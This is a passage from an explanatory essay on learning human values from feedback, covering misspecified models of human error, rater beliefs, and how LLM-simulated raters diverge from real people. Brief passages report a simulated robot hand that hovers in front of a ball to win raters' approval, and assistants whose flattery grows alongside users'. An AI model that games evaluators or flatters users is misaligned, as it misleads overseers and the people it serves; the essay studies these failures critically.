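The method that predicted moves most accurately learned almost nothing about the rewards. Its reward score was 2.6% for all twelve simulated people, which suggests that the rewards it inferred barely depended on whose moves it was given. The exact planner recovered the rewards best, even though it predicted moves worst. Several moves are often equally good, which lowers every method's accuracy, but this doesn't explain why the most accurate method did so badly on rewards.

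Assumptions help only when they are roughly right. The exact planner's score fell from 98.1% to 8.7% when the same simulated person's choices became noisy. Averaged over all twelve simulated people, the two methods that learned biases with a suitable starting point scored 86.4% and 89.5% of the maximum. Networks trained to assume noisy rationality scored 79.7%, and those trained to assume perfect rationality scored 67.0%. Shah and colleagues still concluded that the benefit of learning biases was small compared with the accuracy lost by using a neural network as the planner. That conclusion may be out of date because it concerns planning networks from 2019. But a better network would not prevent the failure of learning from scratch, which follows from Armstrong and Mindermann's result.

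Steinhardt and Evans explain in *Model misspecification and inverse reinforcement learning* (2017) how similar failures could arise with real people. Suppose someone does boring work for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring work predicts 99% of the days correctly. A model that includes the goal could predict every day correctly, but a few small mistakes about the details would make it less accurate than the first model.

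They also simulated Alice, who has nine days to write a paper and writes it on the last. A model that assumes she is rational apart from random noise assigns a very high probability, after six days, to her not caring about the paper. When she writes it, the model attributes the whole sequence to noise and returns to roughly its original estimate of how much she cares. A second model allows for the possibility that Alice gives too much weight to the present, and it never assigns a high probability to her not caring.

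### What a correct error model is worth

A developer who does have the right model of human error can learn a great deal from people's mistakes. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, studied this with simulated people, because nobody knows a real person's true reward function to check the answers against. They started from the standard calculation for a rational agent, which values each action by its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows, and altered one part at a time. For instance, changing the probabilities made the simulated person optimistic, and discounting the future more heavily made them short-sighted.

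The first tests used 20 small random environments, each with 64 possible reward functions. A learner that knew a person's exact bias observed up to 30 of their moves and updated its beliefs about the rewards. For every type of bias except a form of loss aversion, the learner inferred more from the biased person than from a rational one at one or more strengths of the bias.

In a driving simulation, a driver who plans far ahead merges between two cars in the same way whether they care a little or a lot about speed. A short-sighted driver who cares a lot about speed goes off the road to overtake. Identifying the right one of four possible reward functions would give a learner 1.39 units of information. The learner gained 0.004 units from watching the far-sighted driver and 0.696 from watching the most short-sighted one.

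Similarly, a perfect rater giving preference labels always picks the better answer, whether its reward is higher by 0.5 or by 3. A noisy rater with β = 1 picks it 62% of the time in the first case and 95% in the second, so how often the noisy rater picks the better answer also indicates the size of the difference. Chan and colleagues prove that in some two-option problems, noisy choices identify the reward completely while perfect choices give no information about it.

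When the learner used the wrong error model, treating systematically biased people as merely noisy, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its initial beliefs. Knowing the type of bias but not its strength was often enough to do much better than assuming noise. In World 1, a developer who put the length bonus at 0.7 instead of 1 would still find the short answer ahead by 0.2. But the developer would first have to know that raters overrate length, and could not learn this from the labels alone.

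### How accurate the error model has to be

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) show in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that a small mistake in the error model can, in the worst case, severely distort the inferred reward. When actions vary continuously, as with the angle of a steering wheel, for any assumed model and any data there could be a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose reward the learner gets badly wrong. However, this person is contrived, because their behaviour departs from the model only at the exact actions in the data.

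Hong and colleagues then prove a more hopeful result under a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if people turn away from an action as some reward rises, they must not come back to it as the reward rises further. The average error then has a limit:

Expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × divergence

Here c measures how strongly the condition holds, and the divergence measures how far the model's choice probabilities are from the person's. Halving the divergence halves the limit.

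To test this with real people, the researchers recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. The learner had to infer the pad's position from how they flew. Players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. As the researchers changed the learner's assumed model of the player from a near-perfect one to one that imitated these people, the error in the inferred position fell.

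Better models of people led to better estimates of what they wanted, but this does not answer Christiano. The divergence compares the model with the person *at the person's true reward*. In World 1, a model without a length bonus predicts the labels perfectly if it can give the short answer a reward 0.5 lower than the long answer's. Given the true reward, which is 0.5 higher for the short answer, it would predict that 62.2% of raters pick the short answer, when only 37.8% do. It is a poor model by Hong and colleagues' measure, but a developer could discover this only by already knowing the true reward, as the researchers did because they knew where the landing pad was. They also assume that a single reward function fits the data best, and treat the case of several equally good fits as a separate question.

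Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, argue that this assumption fails in most real cases. They also criticise the use of squared distance to measure error. If the short answer's true lead is 0.5 and the learner infers a lead of 5, the squared error is about 20, yet the learner still prefers the right answer. If the true lead is 0.01 and the learner infers −0.01, the squared error is almost zero, but the learner prefers the wrong answer. Skalse and Abate instead compare reward functions by how they rank courses of action, and conclude that very mild mistakes in the error model can lead to very large errors in the reward.

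The two results are compatible because Hong and colleagues' limit holds only under a condition that may not describe real people. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem that violates it. In preference data, small biases matter most when answers are similar in quality. A length bonus of 0.1 can reverse the inferred order of two answers whose quality differs by 0.05, but not of two that differ by 2.

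### What raters believe about the system

A rater's beliefs can also be mistaken for values. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* examines how raters' choices depend on what they expect the trained system to be able to do. Suppose raters compare two routes for a self-driving car, a fast one along a cliff edge and a slower one inland. Raters who expect the car to drive well may choose the cliff route, while those who expect it to drive badly may choose the inland one, even though they all want to arrive quickly and safely.

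The paper reports an experiment with self-driving cars in a simulator. One group first watched a car drive safely, another watched a car drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. Participants then compared 15 randomly chosen pairs of clips, each showing a faster drive and a more cautious one. The researchers recruited 259 people and analysed 46 in each group after attention checks. Those who saw the crash chose caution more often than those who saw safe driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. The analysis also used only the choices participants made with extremely high confidence. The result is modest evidence that beliefs change preferences, but the participants' values presumably didn't change during a short video.

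A reward model that did not account for these beliefs could treat caution as a dislike of speed and keep penalising speed after the car had learned to drive well. Overestimating the system also causes problems. The paper proves, for a simplified setting, that if a rater's estimate of an action's long-run value differs from the ideal estimate by δ, the trained system loses at most δ / (1 − γ), where γ is the weight the system gives each step relative to the one before. With γ = 0.9, a difference of 1 leads to a loss of at most 10.

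In another test, simulated raters trained an agent on a grid with cliffs, where some of the agent's moves were random. Raters who knew about the randomness usually got better results than raters who expected perfect control, but not always. When half the moves were random, the average return was −7.36 for the raters who knew and −8.45 for those who didn't. When a tenth of the moves were random, the mistaken raters did better, with 3.11 against 1.47.

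### Subtracting an error instead of rewarding it

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose a way to account for a rater's false beliefs when interpreting their feedback. They discuss an early experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. People sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because from the camera's angle it seemed to be holding it. A learning algorithm that ignores this mistake rewards the hand for hovering in front of the ball. If the algorithm includes a model of what people believed they saw, it can attribute their approval to grasping, which is what they wanted.

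In Lang and Forré's theory, people value certain features of a system's behavior. A rating is the sum of the features the rater *believes* are present, each weighted by how much the rater values it. The learner infers these values from the ratings, then applies them to the features *actually* present.

On the honey question, the method would treat all the raters as unaware of botulism, so they believe both answers are safe. Their 65% vote for answer A then implies that they value its extra thoroughness at 0.62. Suppose that in other comparisons, where everyone could see the danger and the answers were otherwise equal, 99% of raters chose the safe answer. With β = 1, this implies that they value safety at ln(0.99 / 0.01), or about 4.6. The developer can then apply the raters' own values to what the answers really contain. A gains 0.62 for thoroughness and loses 4.6 for danger, so B, the right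 answer, wins by about 4.

Here, as in World 1, the learner needs an accurate model of the raters' error to remove its effect. To predict choices in World 1, the learner has to add the true lead of 0.5 and the length bonus of −1, but to train an assistant, it should use only the 0.5. If the developer left the bonus out of the prediction model because it is an error, the learner would have to fit the labels by treating long answers as better. A developer may therefore need to reproduce an error when predicting people to avoid rewarding it when training an assistant.

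If a simulated rater outputs only its choices, its labels contain the sum of the lead and the bonus, just as human labels do, however faithful the simulation is. The developer has to separate the two, either by modelling beliefs, as Lang and Forré suggest, or by another method, such as giving less weight to labels that an LLM judge flags as biased.

Lang and Forré's work is theoretical, and it assumes that the learner knows what raters believe. Even then, the learner may not be able to determine all of their values. If raters thought that every safe answer was also polite, the learner could not tell from their ratings whether they valued safety or politeness. The ambiguity disappears when raters' beliefs vary enough to cover all the combinations of features that can occur. Since nobody can write down a person's beliefs exactly, Lang and Forré suggest using the internal representations of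 large pretrained models, which might contain the features people think in. They leave testing this to future work.

### Premises a critic can reject

Christiano's argument assumes that the system should do better than people. A developer who wants to forecast a survey only needs the system to answer as people would, so "human mimicry and no farther" describes success. The argument is also weaker for narrow tasks where people rarely make mistakes.

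Another premise is that people have values for the learner to find. According to Ghafouri and colleagues, the standard use of preference data assumes that each person has a preference, that the task captures it, and that combining raters recovers the true signal where they disagree. The non-attitudes they found suggest that people sometimes have no preference to capture. Christiano anticipates part of this objection, suspecting that progress in cognitive science may show that the question of what a person really wants "wasn't well defined". If so, a developer with a perfect simulator still wouldn't know how to improve on human choices. The developer would have to choose another target, such as what people say after deliberating, and defend it on its merits.

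The weak assumption that people are roughly rational is enough to rule out absurd explanations of their behavior, such as that they hate everything they do. Critics can therefore say that the impossibility results rely on too strict a standard. Shah and colleagues' experiment supports this, since starting from a roughly rational planner raised the score from 2.6% to 88.5%. But the assumption doesn't settle whether World 1 or World 2 is true, because both are believable accounts of real raters.

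The most promising objection is that developers have evidence besides behaviour. They can run code, consult medical research or ask people what they meant. Shah himself came to a similar view. He told Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, that he was fairly confident that learning a reward function from behaviour alone and then optimising it perfectly would not work. He was more hopeful about assistants that read up on a task, ask people what they want and check their plans with them, though he thought these assistants would still have to account for human biases at some point.

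Outside evidence is most useful where there is a fact to find, as in the honey example. There, the developer only has to add the assumption that parents want to keep their children safe. But outside evidence cannot show whether a reader who likes long answers is making a mistake. The developer can ask the reader, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people's judgements of their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

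## How closely simulated people match real people's mistakes

Christiano assumes the developer has a perfect simulator of a person. In practice, developers prompt a language model to answer as someone else and then have to check how closely its answers resemble that person's. They can compare averages, the spread of answers around the average, which individual gives which answer, and how people behave over an interaction. A simulator can do well on one of these and badly on the others.

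Suppose six people show an assistant their poems and rate its flattering reply from 1 to 7:

| | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Dev | Eva | Finn | Average | Standard deviation | Average miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real ratings | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 4 | 2.1 | |
| Simulator X | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1.7 |
| Simulator Y | 7 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2.1 | 3.3 |

Simulator X matches only the average. Simulator Y also matches the spread, but it predicts the highest score for Ana, who liked the flattery least. A developer who looked only at the average error would choose X, because a guess in the middle of the scale is never very far off.

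Suppose the assistant then says that the poems' endings are weak. Four of the six real people object, and the assistant retracts its criticism. If the simulated users all thank the assistant instead, the developer won't see it give in. This could happen even if the simulator got all six ratings right.

Spread also affects how strong a bias looks. Researchers often report an experiment's result as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. If flattery raises human raters' scores by 1 point and the standard deviation is 2, d is 0.5, a moderate effect. If simulated raters show the same 1-point rise with a standard deviation of 0.25, d is 4, so the bias looks eight times as large.

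### Simulated people who know too much

In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023) gave OpenAI's models the names of invented participants and had them fill in the records of four experiments. In three of these, the larger models behaved much as people do, including in ways that look unwise. Simulated participants turned down unfair shares of $10, even though this left them with nothing. In a simulation of Stanley Milgram's obedience study, 75 of 100 participants kept giving electric shocks to the end, compared with 26 of 40 (65%) in Milgram's experiment.

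The fourth experiment used general-knowledge questions, such as the melting point of aluminium. People's guesses vary widely, and the average of many guesses is often more accurate than most individual guesses. But with the more recent models, most simulated participants gave the exact answer (660 °C), with almost no variation. Aher and colleagues named this the "hyper-accuracy distortion". They wrote half of the ten questions themselves, so the models weren't just repeating the results of an earlier study. When they asked GPT-4 for a story about a five-year-old who wonders how far away the moon is, the child calculated that driving there would take 3,982 hours.

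Nearly all simulated parents with this distortion would choose the safe answer about honey, unlike the real raters.

### Digital twins

Aher and colleagues tested models that are now several generations old, and gave each simulated participant little more than a name. Later researchers supplied much more information. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built digital twins, which are simulated respondents that each imitate one particular person. They gave GPT-4.1 each person's answers to more than 500 questions, including tests of reasoning and of well-known biases. They then ran 19 new studies with 164 outcomes on 1,784 people and their twins.

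| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| None (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| All 500 or so answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Accuracy here is 1 minus the average difference between the twin's answer and the person's, divided by the scale's range, so a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 on a 7-point scale scores 0.833. As with Simulator X, this measure is lenient. The correlation measures whether people who score higher than others have twins who also score higher, and it remained weak. The twins' answers also varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes.

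The correlation is weak partly because much of what people said in these studies was hard to predict from their profiles by any method. Peng and colleagues also trained a conventional statistical model on real people's answers to each new question, answers that the twins were not given. Even with data from 650 people, the model's correlation stayed below 0.29.

Peng and colleagues describe five distortions in the twins' answers. The answers stayed too close to those the model gave without a profile. The twins relied on demographic stereotypes. They were more accurate for people who were well educated, well off and politically moderate. They leaned towards certain opinions, such as trust in other people and acceptance of hiring by algorithm. The fifth distortion, hyper-rationality, is that the twins knew more and reasoned better than the people they imitated.

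For example, the twins tended to show perfect knowledge on questions with correct answers. They also did not show two standard shopping biases. In the attraction effect, a product sells better when the shop adds a similar but clearly worse one. In the compromise effect, shoppers favour whichever option is in the middle of the range.

Peng and colleagues also tested the twins for the default effect, people's tendency to stay with whatever option is already selected. The twins showed no default effect in a newly designed experiment, but a strong one in a classic design that Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein published in 2003. Peng and colleagues attribute the strong effect to descriptions of the classic experiment in the model's training data. A developer who checks a simulator only against textbook biases may therefore conclude that it makes human mistakes, when it is mostly repeating published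 findings from its training data.

*Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhao, 2025) tested GPT-4, DeepSeek-V3 and other models on nine published experiments on business decisions. The models usually reproduced the direction of the human effect. For example, simulated sellers, like real ones, set a higher minimum price when an auction had more bidders, although in standard auction theory the best minimum price doesn't depend on the number of bidders. But the distribution of simulated answers often had the wrong spread and shape. The matches in direction are also harder to interpret because all nine experiments came from a leading journal, so the models may well have read about them.

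A model may not show a bias even when its training data describes it. People usually choose a certain outcome over a gamble when a question describes the outcomes as gains, but choose the gamble when it describes the same outcomes as losses. This is among the best-known findings in psychology, yet simulated people often chose the certain option under both wordings in *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026), which compared ten models with published experiments. The paper also reports that half of the human effects with a clear direction vanished or reversed in simulation. Where the direction was right, 54% of the simulated effects were less than half or more than twice as large as the published ones.

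### What a longer profile changes

A newer model might do better, although Peng and colleagues tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro and still got their best correlation, 0.232, from GPT-4.1 with its randomness setting at zero. More recent evidence comes from the latest version of *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), part of the project that simulated 1,052 Americans from interviews. It uses Claude Opus 5.5, a far more capable model than GPT-4.1.

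Given only a person's demographics, the model correctly predicted 60.4% of their answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire. Predicting the most common answer for everyone would have been right 59.3% of the time. Adding a two-hour interview and other survey answers raised accuracy to 72.8%. When people retook the survey two weeks later, they gave the same answer 79.5% of the time.

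Park and colleagues also measured eight distortions, four of which appear here:

| Measure | Demographics only | Interview and survey | Real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of answers, relative to people's | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Average correlation between attitudes and political ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Size of experimental effects, relative to people's | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 |
| Hyper-rationality in economic games | 0.042 | 0.043 | 0.013 |

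The longer profile removed roughly half of seven distortions but had no measurable effect on hyper-rationality. Park and colleagues then fine-tuned a smaller open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' profiles and answers. The fine-tuning reduced most of the distortions further, but in the economic games it only replaced excess rationality with excess generosity.

"Rational" has a narrow meaning in these games. In one of them, the dictator game, a player divides money with a stranger who has no say, and the rational choice is to keep everything. Someone who gives half away does so because they care about fairness or how they look, not by mistake. The result is therefore good evidence that simulators misjudge how people weigh money against other things, but weaker evidence that simulators lack human errors. The twins' perfect factual knowledge is better evidence that human errors are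 missing.

The inflated experimental effects are a more direct problem for anyone studying bias. In one of the five experiments, the effect among people was tiny and not statistically significant (d = 0.04). Simulations that used only demographics showed a significant effect of 0.23, so a developer relying on them would have tried to correct a bias that people didn't have. Simulations that included interviews, like people, showed no significant effect.

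Detailed profiles raised accuracy by 12 percentage points in Park and colleagues' study but hardly at all in Peng and colleagues' study. The models differ, but the questions probably explain much of the gap. Park and colleagues used the General Social Survey, which covers work, religion and politics, topics that people had also discussed in their interviews. They estimate that the answer was stated in the interviews for about one question in ten and could be inferred for another four in ten. Peng and colleagues used new situations that the profiles contained little information about. The profiles didn't help Park and colleagues predict behaviour in the economic games either, where the simulated choices were no closer to a person's than the sample average was.

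More capable models may even have a narrower spread. Park and colleagues note that the older GPT-4o lost little spread when given only demographics, whereas Opus 5.5 lost 30%. In *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (November 2026), Ye, Huo and colleagues compared frontier models with Chiron, which they had fine-tuned on human data. On 25 effects from eight studies that Chiron had not trained on, the frontier models' average errors in Cohen's d ranged from 1.25 to 3.90. Even the smallest of these errors is larger than the largest human effect in Park and colleagues' five experiments, which was 0.90.

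Ye and colleagues trained Chiron on invented respondents whose answers matched the published averages and standard deviations of real experiments, and its average error was 0.22. Developers can therefore train for a realistic spread, at least where human data exist.

### Tastes that people do not have

Some differences between simulated and real people are unrelated to rationality. In *Tastes without distinction*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 to simulate 9,249 people from a 2012 American survey about music. They gave the models seven facts about each person, such as age, race and income, and collected 60 simulated versions of each, 554,940 in all.

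The simulated respondents liked far more music genres than the real people did, which is a simulator artefact. Real people said they liked about 24% of the 17 genres on the list, while their simulated versions liked between 40% and 46%, depending on the model. About 26% of the real respondents liked gospel, compared with between 76% and 89% of the simulated ones.

For each of 136 pairs of genres, Ma and colleagues also measured how strongly liking one went with liking the other, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was similar in the simulated data (0.247) and the real data (0.264), but the values for individual pairs were almost unrelated between the two (r = 0.06). The link between country and bluegrass was 0.33 in the real data and 0.80 in the simulated data, while the link between blues and classic rock was 0.40 in the real data and 0.04 in the simulated data. The simulation also exaggerated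 age differences. Older people were only slightly less likely to enjoy alternative rock in the real survey, but far less likely to in the simulated one.

The same thing could happen with preference labels. Suppose real people who like long answers also tend to like cautious ones, but simulated people who like long answers tend to like flattering ones instead. The average correlation between preferences could match that of real people, and a reward model trained on the simulated labels could still learn the wrong combinations.

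### Predicting a crowd or playing a person

A developer can also ask a model to predict how a whole group will answer. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *SimBench*, collected 20 datasets of human answers and tested 45 models in this way. The models that follow instructions gave percentages, such as 30% for option A and 70% for option B. The score is

S = 100 × (1 − distance from people's answers / distance of an even split from people's answers)

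where the distance between two sets of percentages is the total share of answers that would have to move to turn one into the other. In the honey example, 65% of raters chose A, so an even split is off by 15 points. A model that predicted 56% would be off by 9 points and score 40. A model that predicted that nobody would choose A, because A is wrong, would be off by 65 points and score −333. (In practice, Hu and colleagues divide by the average distance across a dataset, because the formula breaks down when people really do split evenly.)

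The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten of the 45 models scored below zero. All of these models are now old, but the pattern of their results is informative. The top five did well on opinion surveys but badly on some tests of behaviour, such as choices between gambles. They also did badly on questions about manipulativeness and on ratings of jokes.

On two datasets of general-knowledge questions, however, the same five models scored between 44 and 58. They could predict people's wrong answers fairly well, although the simulated participants of Aher and colleagues had given hardly any. The comparison is loose because the questions differ, but the difference in tasks is a plausible explanation for the contrast. A model can have learned both the melting point of aluminium and that most people don't know it. It can use both facts to estimate percentages, but to play one participant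 it has to hold back the right answer and invent a believable wrong one.

The same distinction may explain a disagreement about model size. Hu and colleagues found that larger models simulate people better. In *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) had models play individual people in 30 tests based on studies of online privacy and security, and smaller models often did better. GPT-4.1 Mini scored 61.0 out of 100, while GPT-4.1 scored 50.4. All twelve models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, scored between 50 and 64. Li, Li and colleagues suggest that greater ability makes it harder for a model to imitate the rough shortcuts people use to make privacy decisions.

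Their scoring makes that conclusion less secure. Eleven of the tests concern behaviour, for example whether people reveal more to a casual-looking website than to a formal one. The formula for these tests gives a simulator 50 points if it shows no effect and more points the larger its effect is, regardless of the size of the effect in people. The average of 56 on these tests is therefore only a little above the score for no effect, and a score above 90 could come from a simulator that exaggerates the human effect. The other 19 tests do compare the simulation with published human figures.

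### Ratings of AI assistants

Surveys and psychology experiments are only indirect evidence about simulated raters. *PRISM-X* compared simulated and human ratings of AI assistants directly. The researchers invited back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated AI responses two years earlier, and each person talked to four versions of Meta's Llama model without knowing which was which. One version was unmodified, and another had a description of the participant in its prompt. The researchers had fine-tuned the other two on ratings from the earlier study, one on everyone's pooled ratings and the other with an adjustment for each individual.

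Each participant held four rounds of conversations, each on a different topic: anything they liked, their values, something controversial and their emotional wellbeing. After each round, they ranked the four assistants. GPT-4o then ranked the assistants in the participant's place, based on either the participant's own transcripts or new conversations that GPT-4o held itself.

#### The right ranking from the wrong people

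People liked the individually adjusted assistant best, followed by the one trained on pooled ratings, the unmodified one and the one with the prompt. GPT-4o produced the same order when it held its own conversations. When it read the human transcripts, it swapped the top two, which had been close. Its estimates of the assistants' popularity correlated with the human estimates at 0.98 for new conversations and 0.99 for transcripts. With only four assistants, however, a high correlation would be easy to get.

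For individuals, the researchers used Kendall's tau. Four assistants make six pairs. Tau is the number of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite orders, all divided by six. It is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for random ones.

| Comparison with the person's ranking | Average tau | Pairs in the same order | Same favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0 | 50% | 25% |
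| GPT-4o after its own conversations | 0.11 | about 56% | 32.3% |
| GPT-4o after reading the person's transcripts | 0.22 | 61% | 40.1% |
| The person's own scores from the same round | 0.57 | about 79% | 68.8% |

The last row is the self-consistency baseline. Participants also scored each conversation from 0 to 100, and the researchers turned those scores into a ranking. People contradicted themselves on about a fifth of the pairs within a single sitting, and GPT-4o differed from the person much more than that.

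The baseline is a fairer ceiling for the transcript condition, where GPT-4o and the participant judged the same conversations, than for the other condition, where GPT-4o judged different ones. The participants' rankings might also have changed if they had held four new conversations, but *PRISM-X* does not measure how much.

#### Shared biases and a new one

GPT-4o's simulated raters shared some human preferences. For every extra 100 characters in an assistant's replies, the odds that a rater ranked it first rose by 15%, and the increase was about the same for simulated and human raters. Both groups also favoured assistants that flattered the user, to a similar degree. Human raters tended to prefer an assistant that behaved like a companion, but the simulated raters did not.

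The order in which the assistants appeared affected GPT-4o much more than it affected people. The researchers shuffled the order every time, so each position should have won 25% of the time.

| Who ranked the assistants | First position ranked best | Last position ranked best |
|---|---|---|
| People | 24.1% | 28.6% |
| GPT-4o, reading transcripts | 33.8% | 15.0% |
| GPT-4o, after its own conversations | 44.9% | 7.2% |

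This helps explain how the simulated raters could get the overall ranking right and the individuals wrong. Because of the shuffling, every assistant benefited from the first position about equally often, so the bias cancelled out across nearly 2,000 rounds, but not within a single round. If a developer always showed the new model's answer first, GPT-4o's bias toward the first answer would look like a preference for the new model.

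The match on length and flattery is also between averages. If flattery sways half of the participants strongly and the other half not at all, a simulator that is moderately swayed every time can show the same overall effect. Its labels would then show a moderate bias that neither group has.

#### Conversations that run differently

GPT-4o received the same instructions as the participants but favoured general policy debates, such as universal basic income and remote work. People raised abortion, immigration and the war between Israel and the Palestinians, as well as news from after GPT-4o's training data ended. Simulated conversations resembled each other much more than human ones did. The difference was largest for emotional wellbeing, where people's conversations varied the most.

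The researchers also had GPT-5.4 score how users wrote, from 1 to 10. People averaged 7.3 for naturalness, compared with 2.3 for simulated users, because people wrote in fragments and made grammatical mistakes. Simulated users scored higher for flattering the assistant (3.4 against 1.2) and for reciting facts from their own profiles (3.6 against 1.4). Such over-cooperative users are also poor substitutes for customers.

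These differences in style changed how the assistants behaved. In human conversations, flattery built up on both sides. When a user was one point more flattering, the assistant tended to be 0.15 points more flattering in its next turn, and an extra point of flattery from the assistant went with 0.06 points more from the user. In simulated conversations, the assistant's flattery affected the user in the same way, but when the simulated user became more flattering, the assistant became 0.08 points less flattering.

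The effects are small correlations between turns, not experimental results. But the assistants were the same in both cases, so the reversal probably comes from how the simulated users wrote. A developer testing with simulated users whether an assistant and its user could encourage each other to flatter more would have seen the assistant hold back, even though it did the opposite with real people.

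The researchers used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and gave it only a short profile and a simple prompt. They say their results describe a common but basic method, not the best that simulation can do. They advise developers to shuffle the order of answers, start conversations from current news and adjust the simulated users' writing style to match real people's.

### Why simulators differ from people

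The evidence is strongest for the effect of order. The researchers shuffled the assistants at random, so differences between the assistants can't explain why GPT-4o so often preferred the first. They attribute this preference to the model receiving the answers one after another in a single long text. People, by contrast, saw the four conversations side by side on a screen. That explanation is plausible, but *PRISM-X* did not test it separately.

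Another proposed cause is the training that turns a raw language model into a helpful assistant. Aher and colleagues suspected that training for truthfulness had made their simulated participants hyper-accurate, because the older models did not have the problem. They didn't test this, and the newer models were also more capable, which could also explain the difference.

Hu and colleagues offer better evidence from 13 pairs of models, each with one version from before and one from after instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests. Tuning improved the simulation by up to 40 points on questions where people mostly agreed. The benefit shrank as people disagreed more (r = −0.94), and tuning made the simulation worse on the questions that divided people most. A statistical analysis split the average effect into a gain of 6.5 points, probably from following instructions better,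 and a loss of 1.7 points from less varied predictions.

There is a theoretical reason to expect this loss. A raw model learns to give some probability to everything people write, including unpopular opinions and mistakes, while reinforcement learning rewards a model for concentrating on whichever answer scores best. The comparison is imperfect, though, because Hu and colleagues read the raw models' predictions directly from next-word probabilities but asked the tuned models to write out percentages. Their result also concerns the spread of answers, so it doesn't show that training for truthfulness in particular makes simulated people too knowledgeable.

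Memorisation of published experiments is the explanation with the least direct support. It fits the contrast between the new and the classic default experiments well, and Peng and colleagues saw the same tendency in other studies where there was a clear prediction in the literature. But they did not examine the training data, and the two experiments may have differed in other ways. Memorisation also doesn't explain why simulated people so often fail to show the famous effect of gain and loss wording.

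Some researchers also blame reasoning, arguing that a model that thinks for longer will behave less like someone who answers on instinct. So far the differences are too small to show much. Extra reasoning lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on SimBench from 40.8 to 39.5 and raised OpenAI's o4-mini's from 27.8 to 29.0. In the privacy tests, GPT-5 scored 60.0 with minimal reasoning and 59.1 with more. Li and colleagues also tried telling models to weigh pros and cons with limited attention, as people do. This raised the average score by about 2.6 points but made simulated answers to attitude surveys slightly worse.

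### Neither faithful nor corrected

A developer who simply asks a model to act as an ordinary rater is therefore unlikely to get either a faithful or a corrected simulator. On the honey question, the simulated rater would probably know about botulism and choose the safe answer, unlike most of the people it stands for. Given two safe answers, it would tend to choose the longer one, as people do, perhaps mistakenly. If the answers were equally long, it might well choose whichever came first, which people rarely do. The developer could not tell from the labels alone which human errors the simulator had left out, which it had kept and which errors it had added.

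## Random error and disagreement in simulated ratings

Language models prompted to act as raters are usually more consistent than people. A developer who wants a more faithful simulator can flip some of their labels at random. These flips favour neither answer, but they still affect the reward model.

### What flipped labels do to a reward model

Suppose 80% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, and the developer flips a quarter of the labels. A keeps three quarters of its own votes and gains a quarter of B's:

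0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 20% = 65%

A still wins, and with enough labels it would win at any flip rate below 50%. But with β = 1, the inferred reward gap falls from ln(0.80 / 0.20) = 1.39 to ln(0.65 / 0.35) = 0.62.

Larger gaps shrink by a larger proportion. If 55% of raters prefer A, the gap falls by half, from 0.20 to 0.10. If 99% prefer A, it falls by more than three quarters, from 4.60 to 1.07. Lowering β would shrink every gap by the same proportion, so it is not equivalent to flipping.

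A developer who knows the flip rate can undo its effect on average. Subtracting 25 points from A's 65% and dividing by 0.5 gives back 80%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the same correction for direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. For a flip rate ε, the corrected loss (the number that training tries to reduce) is

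[(1 − ε) × loss with the label as recorded − ε × loss with the label reversed] / (1 − 2ε)

The division also magnifies chance variation in the labels. At a 25% flip rate, estimating A's 80% as precisely as with clean labels would take almost six times as many labels.

Reward models rarely have much data about any one feature of an answer. Suppose only five comparisons involve an answer that ends with a poem, and 80% of raters dislike the poem. If no labels are flipped, most of the five votes will favour the poem about 6% of the time. If random error flips a quarter of the labels, this happens about 24% of the time. A reward model has to learn about many such features, so flips leave it with more errors for optimisation to exploit.

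Noise in the scores would be less harmful if it were unrelated to the features of an answer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) consider a score that equals true quality plus independent noise. If quality and noise are both normally distributed with the same variance, an answer that scores 4 points above average is really about 2 points better than average, and the rest is luck. Higher scores still go with better answers. Quality can only start to fall if the errors follow some pattern, as when a reward model has learned to give poems high scores and the assistant writes longer and longer ones.

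### Noisy raters in AlpacaFarm

Dubois and colleagues built AlpacaFarm so that researchers could try out training methods on cheap simulated labels before paying for human ones. They tested how inconsistent the simulated raters needed to be:

1. They trained Meta's LLaMA 7B on 10,000 demonstrations of good answers. This was the starting model.
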